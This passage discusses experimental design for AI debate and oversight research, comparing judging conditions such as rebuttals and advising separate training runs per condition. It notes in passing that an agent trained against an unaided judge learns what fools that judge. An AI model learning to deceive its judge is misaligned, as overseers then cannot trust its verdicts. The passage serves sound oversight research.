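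The value of a condition can also depend on whether it is used in training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that rebuttals after the critic's opening made no measurable difference to verdicts on fixed answers. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments with a deliberately weakened judge, letting the model rebut the critique kept verdicts more accurate during training and led to more correct solutions. These results don't contradict each other, since the models and tasks differed, but a team shouldn't rule out a condition for training just because it adds nothing on recorded episodes.

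To compare conditions for training, a team needs to train separate agents from the same starting point, preferably several per condition. Each training run counts as one observation, however many episodes the trained agent produces. The team can still use same-episode pairing to study the judges if it saves episodes at several points in training and has all of them judged under both conditions. These should include episodes from agents trained under each condition, because an agent trained against the unaided judge will have learned what fools that judge in particular.
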